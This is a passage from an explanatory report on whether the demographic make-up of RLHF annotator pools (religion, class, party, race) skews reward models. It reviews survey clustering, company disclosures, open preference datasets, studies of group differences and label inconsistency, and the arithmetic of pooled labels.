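The clusters also describe only part of what people believe. Desmet and colleagues designed them to divide a country as sharply as possible, but when they used 75 dimensions, which capture nearly all the variation in the answers, differences between the clusters accounted for an average of only 6.8 per cent of disagreement. For two equal clusters, that corresponds to a gap of about 26 percentage points on a typical yes-or-no question. The gaps between American social groups are smaller, at 10 to 17 points, though the figures come from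 different surveys and are only roughly comparable.

The researchers tested whether their method, k-means, could recover known groups. They mixed respondents from China, Zimbabwe and the US, hid their nationalities and had k-means sort them into three clusters. One cluster contained 96.5 per cent of the Chinese respondents, another 98.2 per cent of the Zimbabweans and the third 79.5 per cent of the Americans. In German data from 1997, one of two clusters contained 77 per cent of East Germans. These tests show that k-means can recover real groups, but not that every country has two of them.

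Young, Ackland and colleagues (2026), in *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering*, similarly warn that the method, as they use it, puts everyone in either a left-leaning or a right-leaning group, although many people, perhaps most, may belong to neither.

"Values cluster" is best understood as a convenient label for people who give similar answers. In the US, a person near the line between two clusters may have more in common with someone just across it than with a typical member of their own cluster.

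### How American parties moved towards the clusters

American parties now match people's values much better than they did in the 1980s. *Endogenous Partitions* finds that differences between groups of party supporters accounted for less than 5 per cent of disagreement on the two main dimensions before 2000, and about 15 per cent in the 2010s. The gap between the two clusters in their proportion of Democrats grew from five percentage points in 1995 to 29 in 2017.

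In the early 1980s, the average Democrat and the average Republican held almost the same position. By 2017, the average Republican stood at the centre of the larger, more religious cluster. The average Democrat had moved towards the secular cluster but remained closer to the middle. Over the same four decades, disagreement between the clusters stayed at around 40 per cent of the total. Desmet and colleagues conclude that the parties came to represent an existing division in values, and that Americans did not become more divided.

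*Latent Polarization* (2025), a later version of the paper that covers only the US, reaches the same conclusion. *Understanding Social Divisions in the United States*, the same researchers' summary for the economics blog UC3nomics, adds that in 1981 Americans also divided in a second stable way, by their views about institutions and the economy. This second division followed income more closely than the religious one did, and it had disappeared by 2017. Its disappearance fits the broader change in Western voting, in which cultural values have become more important alongside economic interests.

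Young and colleagues disagree that the underlying division is stable. They used k-means to sort respondents to a long-running American election survey into two clusters, based on their answers to 14 questions about policy and society. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average distance between the two clusters' positions grew from 0.22 in 1988 to 0.36 in 2024. Nearly all the increase came between 2008 and 2020. People within each cluster became neither more alike nor more different.

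The choice of questions probably explains much of the disagreement between the two studies. Young and colleagues asked about matters such as health insurance, abortion and racial inequality, while Desmet and colleagues also included questions on trust, family and what children should learn. Americans could have moved apart on political issues without doing so on values in general. Both studies found that Americans' views now match their party more closely than they once did, but party still accounts for only about 15 per cent of disagreement on the two main dimensions.

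### Guessing someone's group from their answers

A person's group can be easy to guess even when the between-group share is small. In *Coming apart?*, Bertrand and Kamenica (2020) measured the distance between American groups by how well they could infer someone's group from what that person thought or did. They compared groups defined by income, education, gender, race and political ideology, using one type of information at a time: social attitudes, media diet, spending, use of time or the name chosen for a newborn.

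One study found that social attitudes had become more different between ideological groups over four decades, and somewhat more different between income groups. The growing ideological divide fits the evidence on parties. Groups can also differ in ways other than attitudes, and the study found that white and non-white Americans had become more different in what they bought.

Guessing someone's group from their answers can work well even when groups differ only modestly on each question, because the guess combines many answers. Suppose again that 60 per cent of churchgoers and 40 per cent of non-religious people say yes to a question. If the groups are equal in size, a guess based on that one answer is right 60 per cent of the time. With 25 unrelated questions that have the same gap, a guess based on the majority of someone's answers is right about 85 per cent of the time, and with 75 questions,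 about 96 per cent. The between-group share on each question is still only 4 per cent. Real survey answers overlap, so each extra question adds less than this example suggests.

For pooled labels, the gap between groups on each comparison matters more than how easily someone could guess an annotator's group from their answers, because a standard reward model doesn't combine an annotator's answers to make that guess.

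## Who supplies the preference labels?

The leading AI companies no longer publish who labels their models' responses. The pools that OpenAI and Anthropic described in 2022 were small and well educated, and in one of them about 20 people supplied most of the labels. Companies have rarely asked annotators about religion or class, so outsiders usually can't check whether the pool is unbalanced on a given cleavage, which is the third of the five steps.

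### The early pools

OpenAI surveyed the contractors who labelled responses for InstructGPT, and 19 of about 40 replied. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) gives similar details for an early Anthropic assistant. Anthropic hired most of its annotators through Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website where people do small tasks for pay. About 30 "select" workers received regular assignments, while a larger general group mainly tried to provoke harmful replies.

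| Pool | Survey replies | Under 35 | White | University degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 19 | 74% | 32% | 89% |
| Anthropic, select workers | 28 | 46% | 68% | 71% |
| Anthropic, general workers | 115 | 25% | 82% | 64% |

These surveys are rough guides. In the InstructGPT survey, each respondent accounts for five percentage points, and more than half of the contractors didn't respond.

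The pools also came from different countries. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22 per cent of the InstructGPT respondents, and Americans 17 per cent. All of Anthropic's workers lived in the US, because spot checks had suggested that MTurk workers elsewhere produced poorer data. A company's pool can also change quickly. In OpenAI's earlier paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the 21 annotators who answered a survey tended to be white and American.

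*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot whose annotators were all UK residents with English as their first language. Of the annotators, 81 per cent were white and only 12 per cent were 55 or older.

### Which cleavages the surveys recorded

OpenAI and Anthropic reported their annotators' gender, age, ethnicity and education in 2022, but not their religion, politics or income. DeepMind recorded household income as well as education, which gives a rare indication of class. PRISM, a later research dataset, includes religion, and Community Alignment, a dataset built by Zhang and colleagues, includes political orientation.

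Annotator pools in other labelling work can lean well to one side. *Voices in a Crowd* (2024) describes two projects in which people judged sentences from the news. Among 784 annotators who looked for media bias, 44 per cent placed themselves on the left and 27 per cent on the right. Among 398 who judged statements about global warming, 46 per cent were Democrats and 21 per cent Republicans. Neither project trained a chatbot, and another company using another website might recruit a different mix.

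Education is a weak clue to the politics of the other pools. Graduates now lean left in most Western democracies, so a pool of American graduates probably leans towards the Democrats. Education is a much less useful clue for InstructGPT, whose annotators came mostly from countries with other party systems. It is also a poor guide to annotators' religion.

### Three open datasets

Researchers can examine three large collections of labels directly. Anthropic released much of its 2022 data. PRISM contains 8,011 live conversations between 21 language models and people from 75 countries, recruited by Kirk, Bartolo and colleagues (2024). Their paper, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, breaks the participants down by religion, ethnicity and education. Community Alignment covers the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The figures below come from Zhang and colleagues, except for the averages, which are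 calculated from the first two rows.

| | Anthropic | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Average comparisons per annotator | 1,473 | 18 | 65 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| People in balanced subsets | None | 473 (US and UK) | 2,215 (five countries) |
| Links labels to individual annotators | No | Yes | Yes |

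The figure of 115 survey respondents for Anthropic is probably too low. Zhang and colleagues count the 28 select workers among the 115, but Anthropic's own table lists the two groups separately, which would make 143 in total. Anthropic's annotators still supplied far more labels each than the annotators in the other two datasets.

The balanced subsets match target populations on age, gender and ethnicity. They can still contain too few religious people or manual workers, unless religion and occupation correlate closely with those three traits.

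Zhang and colleagues also wanted to match education and found it the hardest trait to balance. People who do online labelling tend to be well educated, and every annotator needed some English to follow the instructions, even in Brazil or Italy. Women in India and people over 55 were also hard to recruit. Men made up 69 per cent of the full Indian pool, and people over 55 often needed help by video call to use the software. The researchers had aimed to match each country's generative AI users, who may differ from its adult population.

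### Counting labels instead of people

A reward model learns from labels, so someone who supplies 1,000 of them has far more influence than someone who supplies ten. What matters is each group's share of the labels:

share of labels = (annotators in the group × their average number of labels) / all labels

A group's share of the preference labels can differ greatly from its share of the people who supply them. Bai and colleagues found that the roughly 20 most prolific workers had produced about 80 per cent of Anthropic's data.

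Suppose a pool contains 50 churchgoers and 50 non-religious people, and 20 of the 100 supply 80 per cent of the labels. If 14 of those 20 are churchgoers, churchgoers supply 65 per cent of the labels, despite being half of the pool. Even if religion had no effect on how many labels people supplied, chance would produce an imbalance at least this large, in either direction, about 8 per cent of the time.

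Statisticians measure this problem with the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each annotator's share of the labels. In the example, each prolific annotator supplies 4 per cent of the labels and each of the others 0.25 per cent. The effective sample size is about 31, so this pool of 100 represents the wider population no more precisely than 31 people who each supply the same number of labels.

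The annotators who supply the most labels aren't a random selection either. About half of Anthropic's select workers came from MTurk and half from Upwork, another freelancing website. The MTurk workers usually supplied 80 to 85 per cent of the group's weekly comparisons. Anthropic paid them by the task and the Upwork workers by the hour, which encouraged the MTurk workers to finish conversations faster. Traits more common among MTurk workers therefore gained influence over the model.

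Rules about which labels to keep can also change whose preferences the data reflects. Anthropic discarded comparisons in which the worker had chosen the weakest level of preference. Suppose that churchgoers strongly prefer a religious reply to someone who is grieving, while non-religious people only slightly prefer a secular one. Discarding the weak preferences would raise the churchgoers' share of the remaining labels.

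Outsiders can't calculate what share of Anthropic's labels each group supplied, because the demographic survey was anonymous and the published comparisons don't identify who made them. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) notes that Meta included Anthropic's public data when it trained the reward models for Llama 2. The same few people may therefore have influenced Llama 2 as well, although Meta also collected about 1.4 million comparisons of its own, which would have limited that influence.

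Community Alignment spreads the work much more evenly among annotators. The median annotator completed 26 conversations. The busiest completed 249 but supplied less than half a per cent of the comparisons.

### Who does the work now

Chalkidis searched the public documents on six model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The newest model was GPT-5, from August 2025. Nearly all the information about annotators came from the earliest papers, while later documents focused on test results and new abilities.

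OpenAI has given no details of its annotators in the documents for GPT-4 and later models. Meta didn't report how many people made Llama 2's comparisons or who they were. Google wrote that it considers gender, age and ethnic diversity for "certain" data projects, but didn't say whether these include preference labels. The documents for Gemma and Qwen contain nothing about how the companies chose annotators.

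Reporting on the workforce partly fills the gap. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America report produced by the union's Alphabet branch and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 US data workers and 15 interviews. The median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or about $22,600 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance, and 86 per cent worried about meeting their financial commitments. The survey covers data work in general, including rating search results, and a union may hear more from dissatisfied workers than contented ones.

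Other annotators earn much more. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes platforms such as Mercor and Surge, which recruit programmers, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists to train models for companies including OpenAI and Meta. Some jobs pay $150 an hour or more. The recruits also include underemployed writers, professionals facing layoffs and recent graduates with advanced degrees who can't find other work.

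Annotators are in very different economic positions, so a pool's class make-up depends on which of them a company hires. Hiring experts is likely to make the pool more highly educated. That may have little effect when the experts check code or legal reasoning, but more when they judge advice about family life.

Working conditions may also weaken the link between annotators' values and their labels. In the union's survey, 87 per cent of workers regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Of those who had an estimated time for each task, more than half felt it was often too short for accurate work. A hurried annotator might choose the longer or tidier reply without considering the values it expresses.

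### Written guidelines

Companies tell annotators what to reward, which limits how much the annotators' own values affect the labels. For InstructGPT's training data, OpenAI told annotators to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. Ouyang and colleagues also answered the annotators' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room.

The instructions given to annotators can visibly affect a model. InstructGPT sometimes hedged when a question had a clear answer, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was partly because they had told annotators to reward humility about what the model knows.

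But guidelines leave many choices open. A religious and a secular reply to a grieving person can both be helpful, truthful and harmless. For borderline cases in its final evaluations, OpenAI told annotators to choose the reply they would rather receive from a customer assistant, so they decided these cases by their own taste.

Other projects gave annotators even more freedom. Anthropic mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, although it warned them not to reward false claims. For the Community Alignment dataset, Zhang and colleagues told annotators to use only their own opinions and to ignore what the company might value. Who the annotators are should therefore matter more for Community Alignment than for InstructGPT, as long as the candidate responses differ in the values they express.

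### Screening for agreement

OpenAI also chose annotators partly by how often they agreed with its researchers. Candidates ranked responses and flagged sensitive text, including political and judgemental content. The researchers then compared the candidates' answers with their own. The pass mark was about 75 per cent agreement, though OpenAI didn't apply it rigidly. OpenAI asked candidates which cultural groups' sensitivities they could recognise, because the law prevented it from hiring by demographic group.

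This kind of screening could make a pool less balanced. Suppose a test has 20 comparisons and candidates must agree with the researchers on at least 15 to pass. Secular candidates agree with the researchers 80 per cent of the time on average, and religious candidates 70 per cent. About 80 per cent of the secular candidates would pass, but only 42 per cent of the religious ones. If equal numbers applied, the final pool would be about two-thirds secular, even though nobody asked about religion.

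The available evidence suggests that OpenAI's screening had little effect on most labels. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of annotators from the same vendors without screening them, and this group preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 by margins similar to those of the screened group. The unscreened annotators agreed with each other 77 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for the screened annotators. However, sensitive subjects came up only occasionally, and an overall comparison between models could miss a disagreement about religion.

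Anthropic picked workers whose conversations were sophisticated and varied, which may have favoured educated people. It didn't screen for agreement, and its researchers and workers later agreed on only about 63 per cent of comparisons, when guessing would have produced 50 per cent. Zhang and colleagues removed more than 350 annotators for inattention or poor-quality work, not for their opinions.

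### Feedback from AI systems

Companies can also replace some human labels with AI-generated ones. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model judges or rewrites responses according to a written list of principles, called a constitution. Anthropic presented this as a way to state a model's values explicitly instead of letting human feedback set them implicitly. The constitution it published in 2023 drew partly on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and encouraged the model to consider non-Western perspectives.

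When an AI model supplies the preference labels, a skew in the annotator pool has no direct effect on them. The people who wrote the principles and the model that applies them have more influence, and the model may have learned habits from earlier human labels. AI feedback could therefore weaken an imbalance among annotators or repeat it.

Developers still used human judgements in 2025. Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 describe workers on outside platforms who select the responses they prefer, and its May 2025 wording for Claude 4 is similar. Meta had already reported that models generated most of Llama 3's post-training data, and for Llama 4 it combined human data from vendors with AI-generated data. Chalkidis found no figures for how many human comparisons went into GPT-5, Claude 4 or Gemini 2.5.

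## Do different groups prefer different AI responses?

Groups sometimes prefer different AI responses, but an annotator's group usually predicts their labels much less well than a voter's group predicts their vote. Researchers have found wide gaps between groups on a few subjects, such as racial violence, but the gaps are narrow on average. They have mostly compared annotators by gender, age, race and education, and seldom by religion or class. This evidence concerns the second of the five steps, from differences in values to differences in labels.

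### A survey in five countries

Before collecting the Community Alignment dataset, Zhang and colleagues ran a survey to find out which values people want a chatbot's responses to express. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 15,000 people in all. Each person saw 20 prompts from a list of 60 everyday requests, such as help with writing or ideas for a trip, and chose the best of four responses to each.

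Most prompts tested one of the two main dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel had identified in people's answers to the World Values Survey. One dimension runs from traditional values, which emphasise religion and custom, to secular-rational values, which emphasise reason and social change. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which put individual autonomy first. For each prompt, the researchers prepared one response at each end of the dimension and a balanced one in between. The fourth response was an unedited reply from Meta's Llama 3.3 model.

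The researchers scored a secular choice as 1, a balanced choice as 0.5 and a traditional choice as 0, then averaged each person's scores. Someone who chose three secular replies, two balanced ones and one traditional one would score 0.67. They scored the other dimension the same way, with self-expression at 1 and survival at 0. For the main analysis, they left out any prompt on which the person preferred Llama's reply.

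People's scores varied widely in every country, and each of the four combinations of values had many people who clearly favoured it. But the scores had a single peak, close to "balanced", rather than splitting into two camps.

Some of the variation must be due to chance. Only about 14 of each person's 20 prompts concerned these dimensions, or roughly seven per dimension. If everyone had picked at random among the three prepared responses, their scores would have had a standard deviation of about 0.15. This much random variation can also hide a division between two groups, because two equal bell curves, when combined, have separate peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart, or about 0.3 here. The survey therefore rules out a population split between firmly traditional and firmly secular people, but not one split between two more moderate groups.

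The 21 language models that Zhang and colleagues tested varied much less than people did. Each model replied to the same prompts, and GPT-4o judged whether each reply leaned further towards one end of the dimension than the balanced response. GPT-4o had matched the researchers' classifications 80 to 91 per cent of the time. In English, almost every model's average score was on the secular and self-expression side.

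Only 41 per cent of people matched those scores, meaning that they scored at least as high on both dimensions as the lowest-scoring model. The other 59 per cent preferred replies that were more traditional, or more focused on security, than those of any model. The models' lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

These results compare individuals with models, so they don't show whether the people who chose traditional replies were mostly churchgoers, manual workers or members of some other group.

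### Preferences that no candidate expresses

A religious annotator choosing between two secular replies might pick the shorter one. That label contains information about length but not religion, so the number of religious people in the pool makes no difference for such a comparison.

Comparisons like this are common because developers usually generate candidates by asking a model the same question several times, with a setting called temperature controlling how randomly it picks each word. Zhang and colleagues found that, averaged across the 21 models, only 15 per cent of four-response sets included a traditional reply and 30 per cent included a survival-oriented one. Raising the temperature didn't reliably help. It changed the wording of the replies more than their values.

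To fix this, the researchers had a single model write all four responses together and told it to make them "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with a traditional reply rose to 60 per cent, and the share with a survival-oriented reply to 53 per cent, although the instruction didn't mention either. In 1,000 sets, annotators would have about 600 chances to choose a traditional reply, up from 150.

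Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the candidate replies affect what a model can learn. They prepared three datasets from PRISM prompts: repeated samples from one Llama model, the original replies from 21 models, and deliberately varied replies from one Llama model. GPT-4o acted as an annotator who always chose the reply closest to a particular value, such as tradition. The researchers used each dataset to steer two Llama models towards that value with four methods.

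Models trained on either kind of ordinary candidate responses expressed the chosen value better than the original model only about as often as chance would predict, even though every label favoured that value. Models trained on varied candidates did so in about 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons. Responses from one model asked for variety were more useful than responses sampled separately from 21 models.

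GPT-4o both labelled the data and graded the results, so the experiment isolates the effect of the candidates. Real annotators are less consistent, so a model would probably learn less from the same number of their labels.

Models also give uniform advice on personal dilemmas. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,262 situations with two possible actions, such as helping a friend study or getting enough sleep before an exam. For each situation, ten people chose an action and 25 models gave advice. Where people split about evenly, repeated answers from the same model still agreed more than 90 per cent of the time on average. Answers from ten models of different families agreed at least 83 per cent of the time.

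At 91 per cent agreement, four replies from one model would all recommend the same action at least two-thirds of the time. Taubenfeld and colleagues told the models to commit to one action, so ordinary replies may hedge more. Even an action that most people prefer could be missing from all four replies. In situations where people largely agreed, some of the most capable models recommended the opposite action 15 to 20 per cent of the time.

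Varied candidate responses let annotators express differences in values, so an unbalanced pool of annotators can influence the result more. A company that makes its candidate responses more varied therefore has more reason to check who its annotators are.

### Where groups label differently

PRISM's participants chose their own topics, and their choices depended partly on who they were. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* tested many possible links between personal traits and topics. After controlling for conversation type, 11 per cent of these links were statistically significant, compared with the roughly 1 per cent expected by chance. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did, and older people talked more about elections. When annotators write their own prompts, a skewed pool can therefore change which subjects a reward model learns about, even if everyone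 judges replies the same way.

People from different places also favoured different models. A small model from the French company Mistral ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and a small Llama model ranked seven places lower among those in Asia. Some of this variation is probably noise, because random samples of 100 participants also produced quite different rankings.

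Another PRISM experiment addresses the worry about unbalanced pools more directly. The researchers let 100 people from one group choose a model for everyone, then measured how well that model suited other people. When only men, only white people or only people aged 45 and over chose, people outside the group tended to get a model that suited them less.

In the American results, a model chosen by 100 white people tended to suit the population as a whole better than one chosen by a representative sample of 100, but it suited non-white people worse. When people compared even the most popular model with three others, they preferred it only 45 per cent of the time.

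PRISM's participants mostly judged replies to different prompts, which makes their ratings hard to compare. In one part of *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), by contrast, 104 Americans all rated the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. The study treated a rater as having judged a conversation unsafe if they answered yes to any of 16 questions about matters such as harm, bias and misinformation.

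*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully promised to be there when they returned. Seventy per cent of the Black raters called this unsafe, compared with 36 per cent of the white raters.

That 34-point gap is as large as many voting gaps, but it comes from only 23 Black and 25 white raters. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 7 to 61 points. The researchers also picked the conversation to illustrate disagreement, so it isn't typical.

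Across a larger set of 1,340 conversations and 252 raters in the US and India, race and gender had no clear effect on their own, but combinations of the two mattered more. The odds that an East Asian woman would call a conversation unsafe were about half those of a white man, while South Asian women were more likely than white raters to see a problem. These estimates are uncertain because the study had only 24 East Asian men and women in total. Age had a clearer effect, although the paper's text and one of its captions give opposite directions for it.

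*GRASP* (2023) used the set of 350 conversations to measure how much the members of each group agreed with each other. Grouping people by age or gender alone revealed no pattern. Among groups defined by both race and gender, white men agreed with each other most and Asian women least. Group membership may therefore predict a person's labels better for some groups than for others.

Aroyo and colleagues also asked in-house safety experts to judge the 350 conversations, and the experts disagreed with the majority of raters on 34 per cent of them. In nearly all these cases, the experts saw a danger that most raters didn't. Whether a company uses experts or ordinary people could therefore affect its safety labels as much as the racial or gender balance of its rater pool.

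### How well groups predict labels

*Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) compares how well information about people explains their labels and their votes. It uses ten datasets in which annotators judged texts for qualities such as offensiveness, politeness and irony. Information about each annotator explained at most 10.6 per cent of the variation in the labels, and under 5 per cent in seven of the ten datasets. The corresponding figure for Americans' votes in the 2012 presidential election was 72 per cent.

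The contrast arises partly because the election survey recorded people's attitudes and behaviour, while most of the labelling projects recorded only basic traits such as age and gender. But one collection of judgements about toxic comments included attitudes, behaviour and basic traits, and they explained only 10.6 per cent of the variation. Hu and Collier suggest that American politics has become so polarised that votes are unusually predictable, while a judgement about a hateful tweet leaves more room for personal interpretation.

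None of the ten collections involved choosing between two chatbot replies. The method also gave each trait one average effect across all the texts, which limits what it can show about cleavages. It would detect that churchgoers find everything slightly more offensive than other people do, but if they took more offence at jokes about religion and less at jokes about atheists, the two differences would cancel out and the method would miss them.

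Even a small between-group share can matter to a pooled reward model, since a share of only 3 per cent can reflect a 17-point gap between two groups. If one of those groups made up 70 per cent of the pool instead of half, the pooled result would move by about 3.4 points, which could reverse only close decisions.

Other researchers have tried to predict each annotator's labels. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) is named after the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. For example, white annotators may be more likely on average to label African-American English as toxic, although many white annotators are not.

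Researchers trained a model on labels from 5,002 Americans who had judged whether online comments were toxic. The model had a separate component for each annotator, so it could learn that person's habits. Adding components for the annotators' gender, age, education or sexual orientation did not significantly improve the model, and randomly assigned groups worked just as well as the real ones.

*Beyond Demographics* (2025) reached a similar result with large language models. Training on annotators' gender, age, race and education didn't significantly improve the models' predictions, but training on individuals' own labels did, by a relatively large margin.

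These experiments are good evidence against treating an annotator as a typical member of a group, but weaker evidence that a pool's make-up doesn't matter. If a model already has a woman's labels, adding her gender does little to improve its predictions of her choices, even if women and men differ on average. But a pooled reward model's scores depend on how many people choose each reply, and a modest difference between groups can change that number even when it barely helps to predict an individual's choice.

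### How partisans judge political answers

If political groups want different things from a chatbot, the differences should be clearest when it discusses politics. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had 24 models answer questions on 30 disputed topics, such as whether to abolish the death penalty. They showed pairs of anonymous answers to 10,007 Americans and asked which way each answer leaned. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), both Democrats and Republicans thought nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. Stanford's Graduate School of Business reports that people saw a left-wing slant in nearly all the models' answers on 18 of the 30 questions.

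Partisans disagreed more about the size of the slant than about its direction. Hall's essay *AI’s Political Architecture* describes a later round of the research, covering models available by late summer 2025. Republicans saw more left-wing slant than Democrats did, but even Democrats saw it in three of the five major models. People rated OpenAI's models as the most slanted in the first round and xAI's Grok as the most slanted in the later one.

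The researchers also asked participants to rate the quality of the answers. Republicans rated Republican-slanted answers higher than other participants did, and Democrats did the same for Democratic-slanted ones. But Republicans, Democrats and independents all gave their highest ratings to answers without a slant. This resembles the peak near "balanced" in the five-country survey.

The apparent preference for neutrality may be partly an illusion, since people may be more likely to call an answer neutral when they agree with it. Respondents also knew the study was about slant, which could have made one-sided answers seem worse than they would in everyday use.

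If most Democrats and Republicans do prefer balanced answers, the mix of parties in an annotator pool should make little difference when annotators choose between a left-wing answer and a balanced one. The larger party is more likely to decide the result when the choice is between a left-wing and a right-wing answer. Balanced answers may be easy to produce. Polarization Research Lab reports that instructing the models to be neutral reduced the left-wing slant that people saw, particularly among Republicans.

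### Whether labels are preferences at all

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse showed that many people give survey answers without having an opinion. When interviewers asked the same people the same political questions months or years apart, the answers to some questions were so inconsistent that they looked random. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People may give them to be polite or to avoid appearing ignorant.

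Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that preference labels have the same problem. They looked at cases where someone had rated the same or nearly the same material more than once. In PRISM, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 20 per cent of these cases. The figure was 36 per cent in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful prompts were.

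One PRISM participant rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A PluriHarms annotator rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100, the maximum for harm, and rated a reworded version of the same request at 0.

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 clearest PRISM cases, in which the prompt, reply and model were identical but the ratings differed. They classed 57 per cent as non-attitudes, including the ratings of "Hello", and 32 per cent as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. For example, a neutral answer about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model might seem fair on one occasion and evasive on another. Most of the remaining cases looked like carelessness or confusion about the task.

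All the inconsistent ratings of generic material, such as greetings, were non-attitudes, while most inconsistent ratings of value-laden material were constructed preferences. On subjects that divide groups, such as religion and politics, annotators may therefore have relevant values but apply them inconsistently. A churchgoer might think about faith when judging one reply to a grieving user and about tone when judging the next.

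When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent annotators from the PluriHarms data, the majority judgement about whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators had rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the other half, so inconsistency was not just random error that averages out.

The flipped majorities don't show that the filtered judgements are better, because removing annotators at random would also flip some close majorities. The link between consistency and strictness may come partly from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to vary. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

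They also found that annotators' demographic traits, ideology and psychology explained little or none of the variation in how inconsistent people were. If inconsistency is about equally common in every group, it should make groups look more alike than they are. For instance, if 30 per cent of each group's labels were random, a true 20-point gap between two groups would shrink to 14 points. This could be one reason annotators' traits predict labels so poorly. It may also help explain the contrast with voting, since people can be loyal to a party for decades without settled views on most of what chatbots discuss.

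However, most disagreement between annotators is probably not error. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis of two preference datasets in which annotators disagreed on more than 30 per cent of examples. Pure error accounted for less than a quarter of those disagreements, and the rest came from causes such as ambiguous requests and different tastes in style, which need not follow any political cleavage.

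These findings are compatible because Ghafouri and colleagues studied people who contradicted themselves, while Xu and colleagues discuss people who disagreed with each other. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that annotators often have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better, and that comparing two actual replies can be easier than answering an abstract question.

Before talking to any models, PRISM participants rated the importance of qualities such as factual accuracy, creativity and reflecting their values. These ratings were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for choosing particular replies. This suggests that what people say they want from AI in general is a poor guide to which replies they reward in practice.

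### Cleavages that researchers have hardly tested

The main studies cover only some of the cleavages that divide voters:

| Source | What people judged | Main groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* | Conversations with chatbots | Gender, age, ethnicity and region; also religion, for choice of topic |
| Homan and colleagues | Safety of chatbot replies | Race, gender, age and education |
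| Orlikowski and colleagues | Toxicity of online comments | Gender, age, education and sexual orientation |
| *Beyond Demographics* | Various subjective qualities of texts | Gender, age, race and education |
| *AI’s Political Architecture* | Slant and quality of political answers | Party |

Religion is the most important gap because it is closely related to both votes and values. PRISM contains a small example of what a test would involve, in which seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked their chatbots whether God exists. Participants disagreed about the replies even though they had asked the same question, but groups of seven are far too small to show whether religion was the reason.

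Class has received even less attention. Several studies include education, which is only one part of class, but the table has no comparisons between manual workers and managers, or between poor and rich people. Moral values are also largely missing. Hu and Collier note that complex moral and political beliefs, which most labelling projects don't record, might explain some of the variation that demographic traits don't.

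Researchers have begun to consider participants' politics in tests that aren't limited to political questions. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) models how people's preferences between AI systems vary with age, ethnicity and politics together, and checks whether combinations of these traits matter beyond their separate effects.

A convincing test of whether religious and non-religious people prefer different replies would need many more people per comparison than most existing studies have. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 20-point gap on one pair of replies, researchers would need about 95 churchgoers and 95 non-religious people. For a 10-point gap, they would need about 390 of each. With about 24 people in each group, as in the lynching example, they could reliably detect only gaps of around 40 points or more.

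In Community Alignment, at least ten people labeled each of 2,582 prompts. That is too few people to compare groups on a single prompt, but researchers could combine many prompts that offer a choice between religious and secular replies if they also knew the annotators' religion.

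## When does pooling labels favour the largest group?

With only two replies, the larger of two groups of annotators can lose only if its members are less united than the smaller group's. With three or more, a group can supply most of the labels and its favourite can still lose. The fourth of the five steps, from an unbalanced pool to a skewed reward model, therefore holds only in some cases. Most of the evidence is mathematical, so it shows what pooling can do under stated assumptions, but not how often this happens in commercial training.

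### Two groups and two replies

Take again the user who is struggling with a loss, and suppose that secular annotators choose the secular reply 60 per cent of the time and religious annotators choose it 40 per cent of the time. If 40 per cent of the target population is secular, the secular reply's share of all choices should be:

0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48

The religious reply narrowly wins. But if 80 per cent of the annotators are secular, the share is:

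0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56

Now the secular reply wins. To see where the eight-point error comes from, let w be the secular share of the pool and v the secular share of the population, and let p and q be the rates at which secular and religious people choose the secular reply. The pool gives wp + (1 − w)q, and the population would give vp + (1 − v)q. Subtracting the second from the first leaves:

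error = (w − v) × (p − q)

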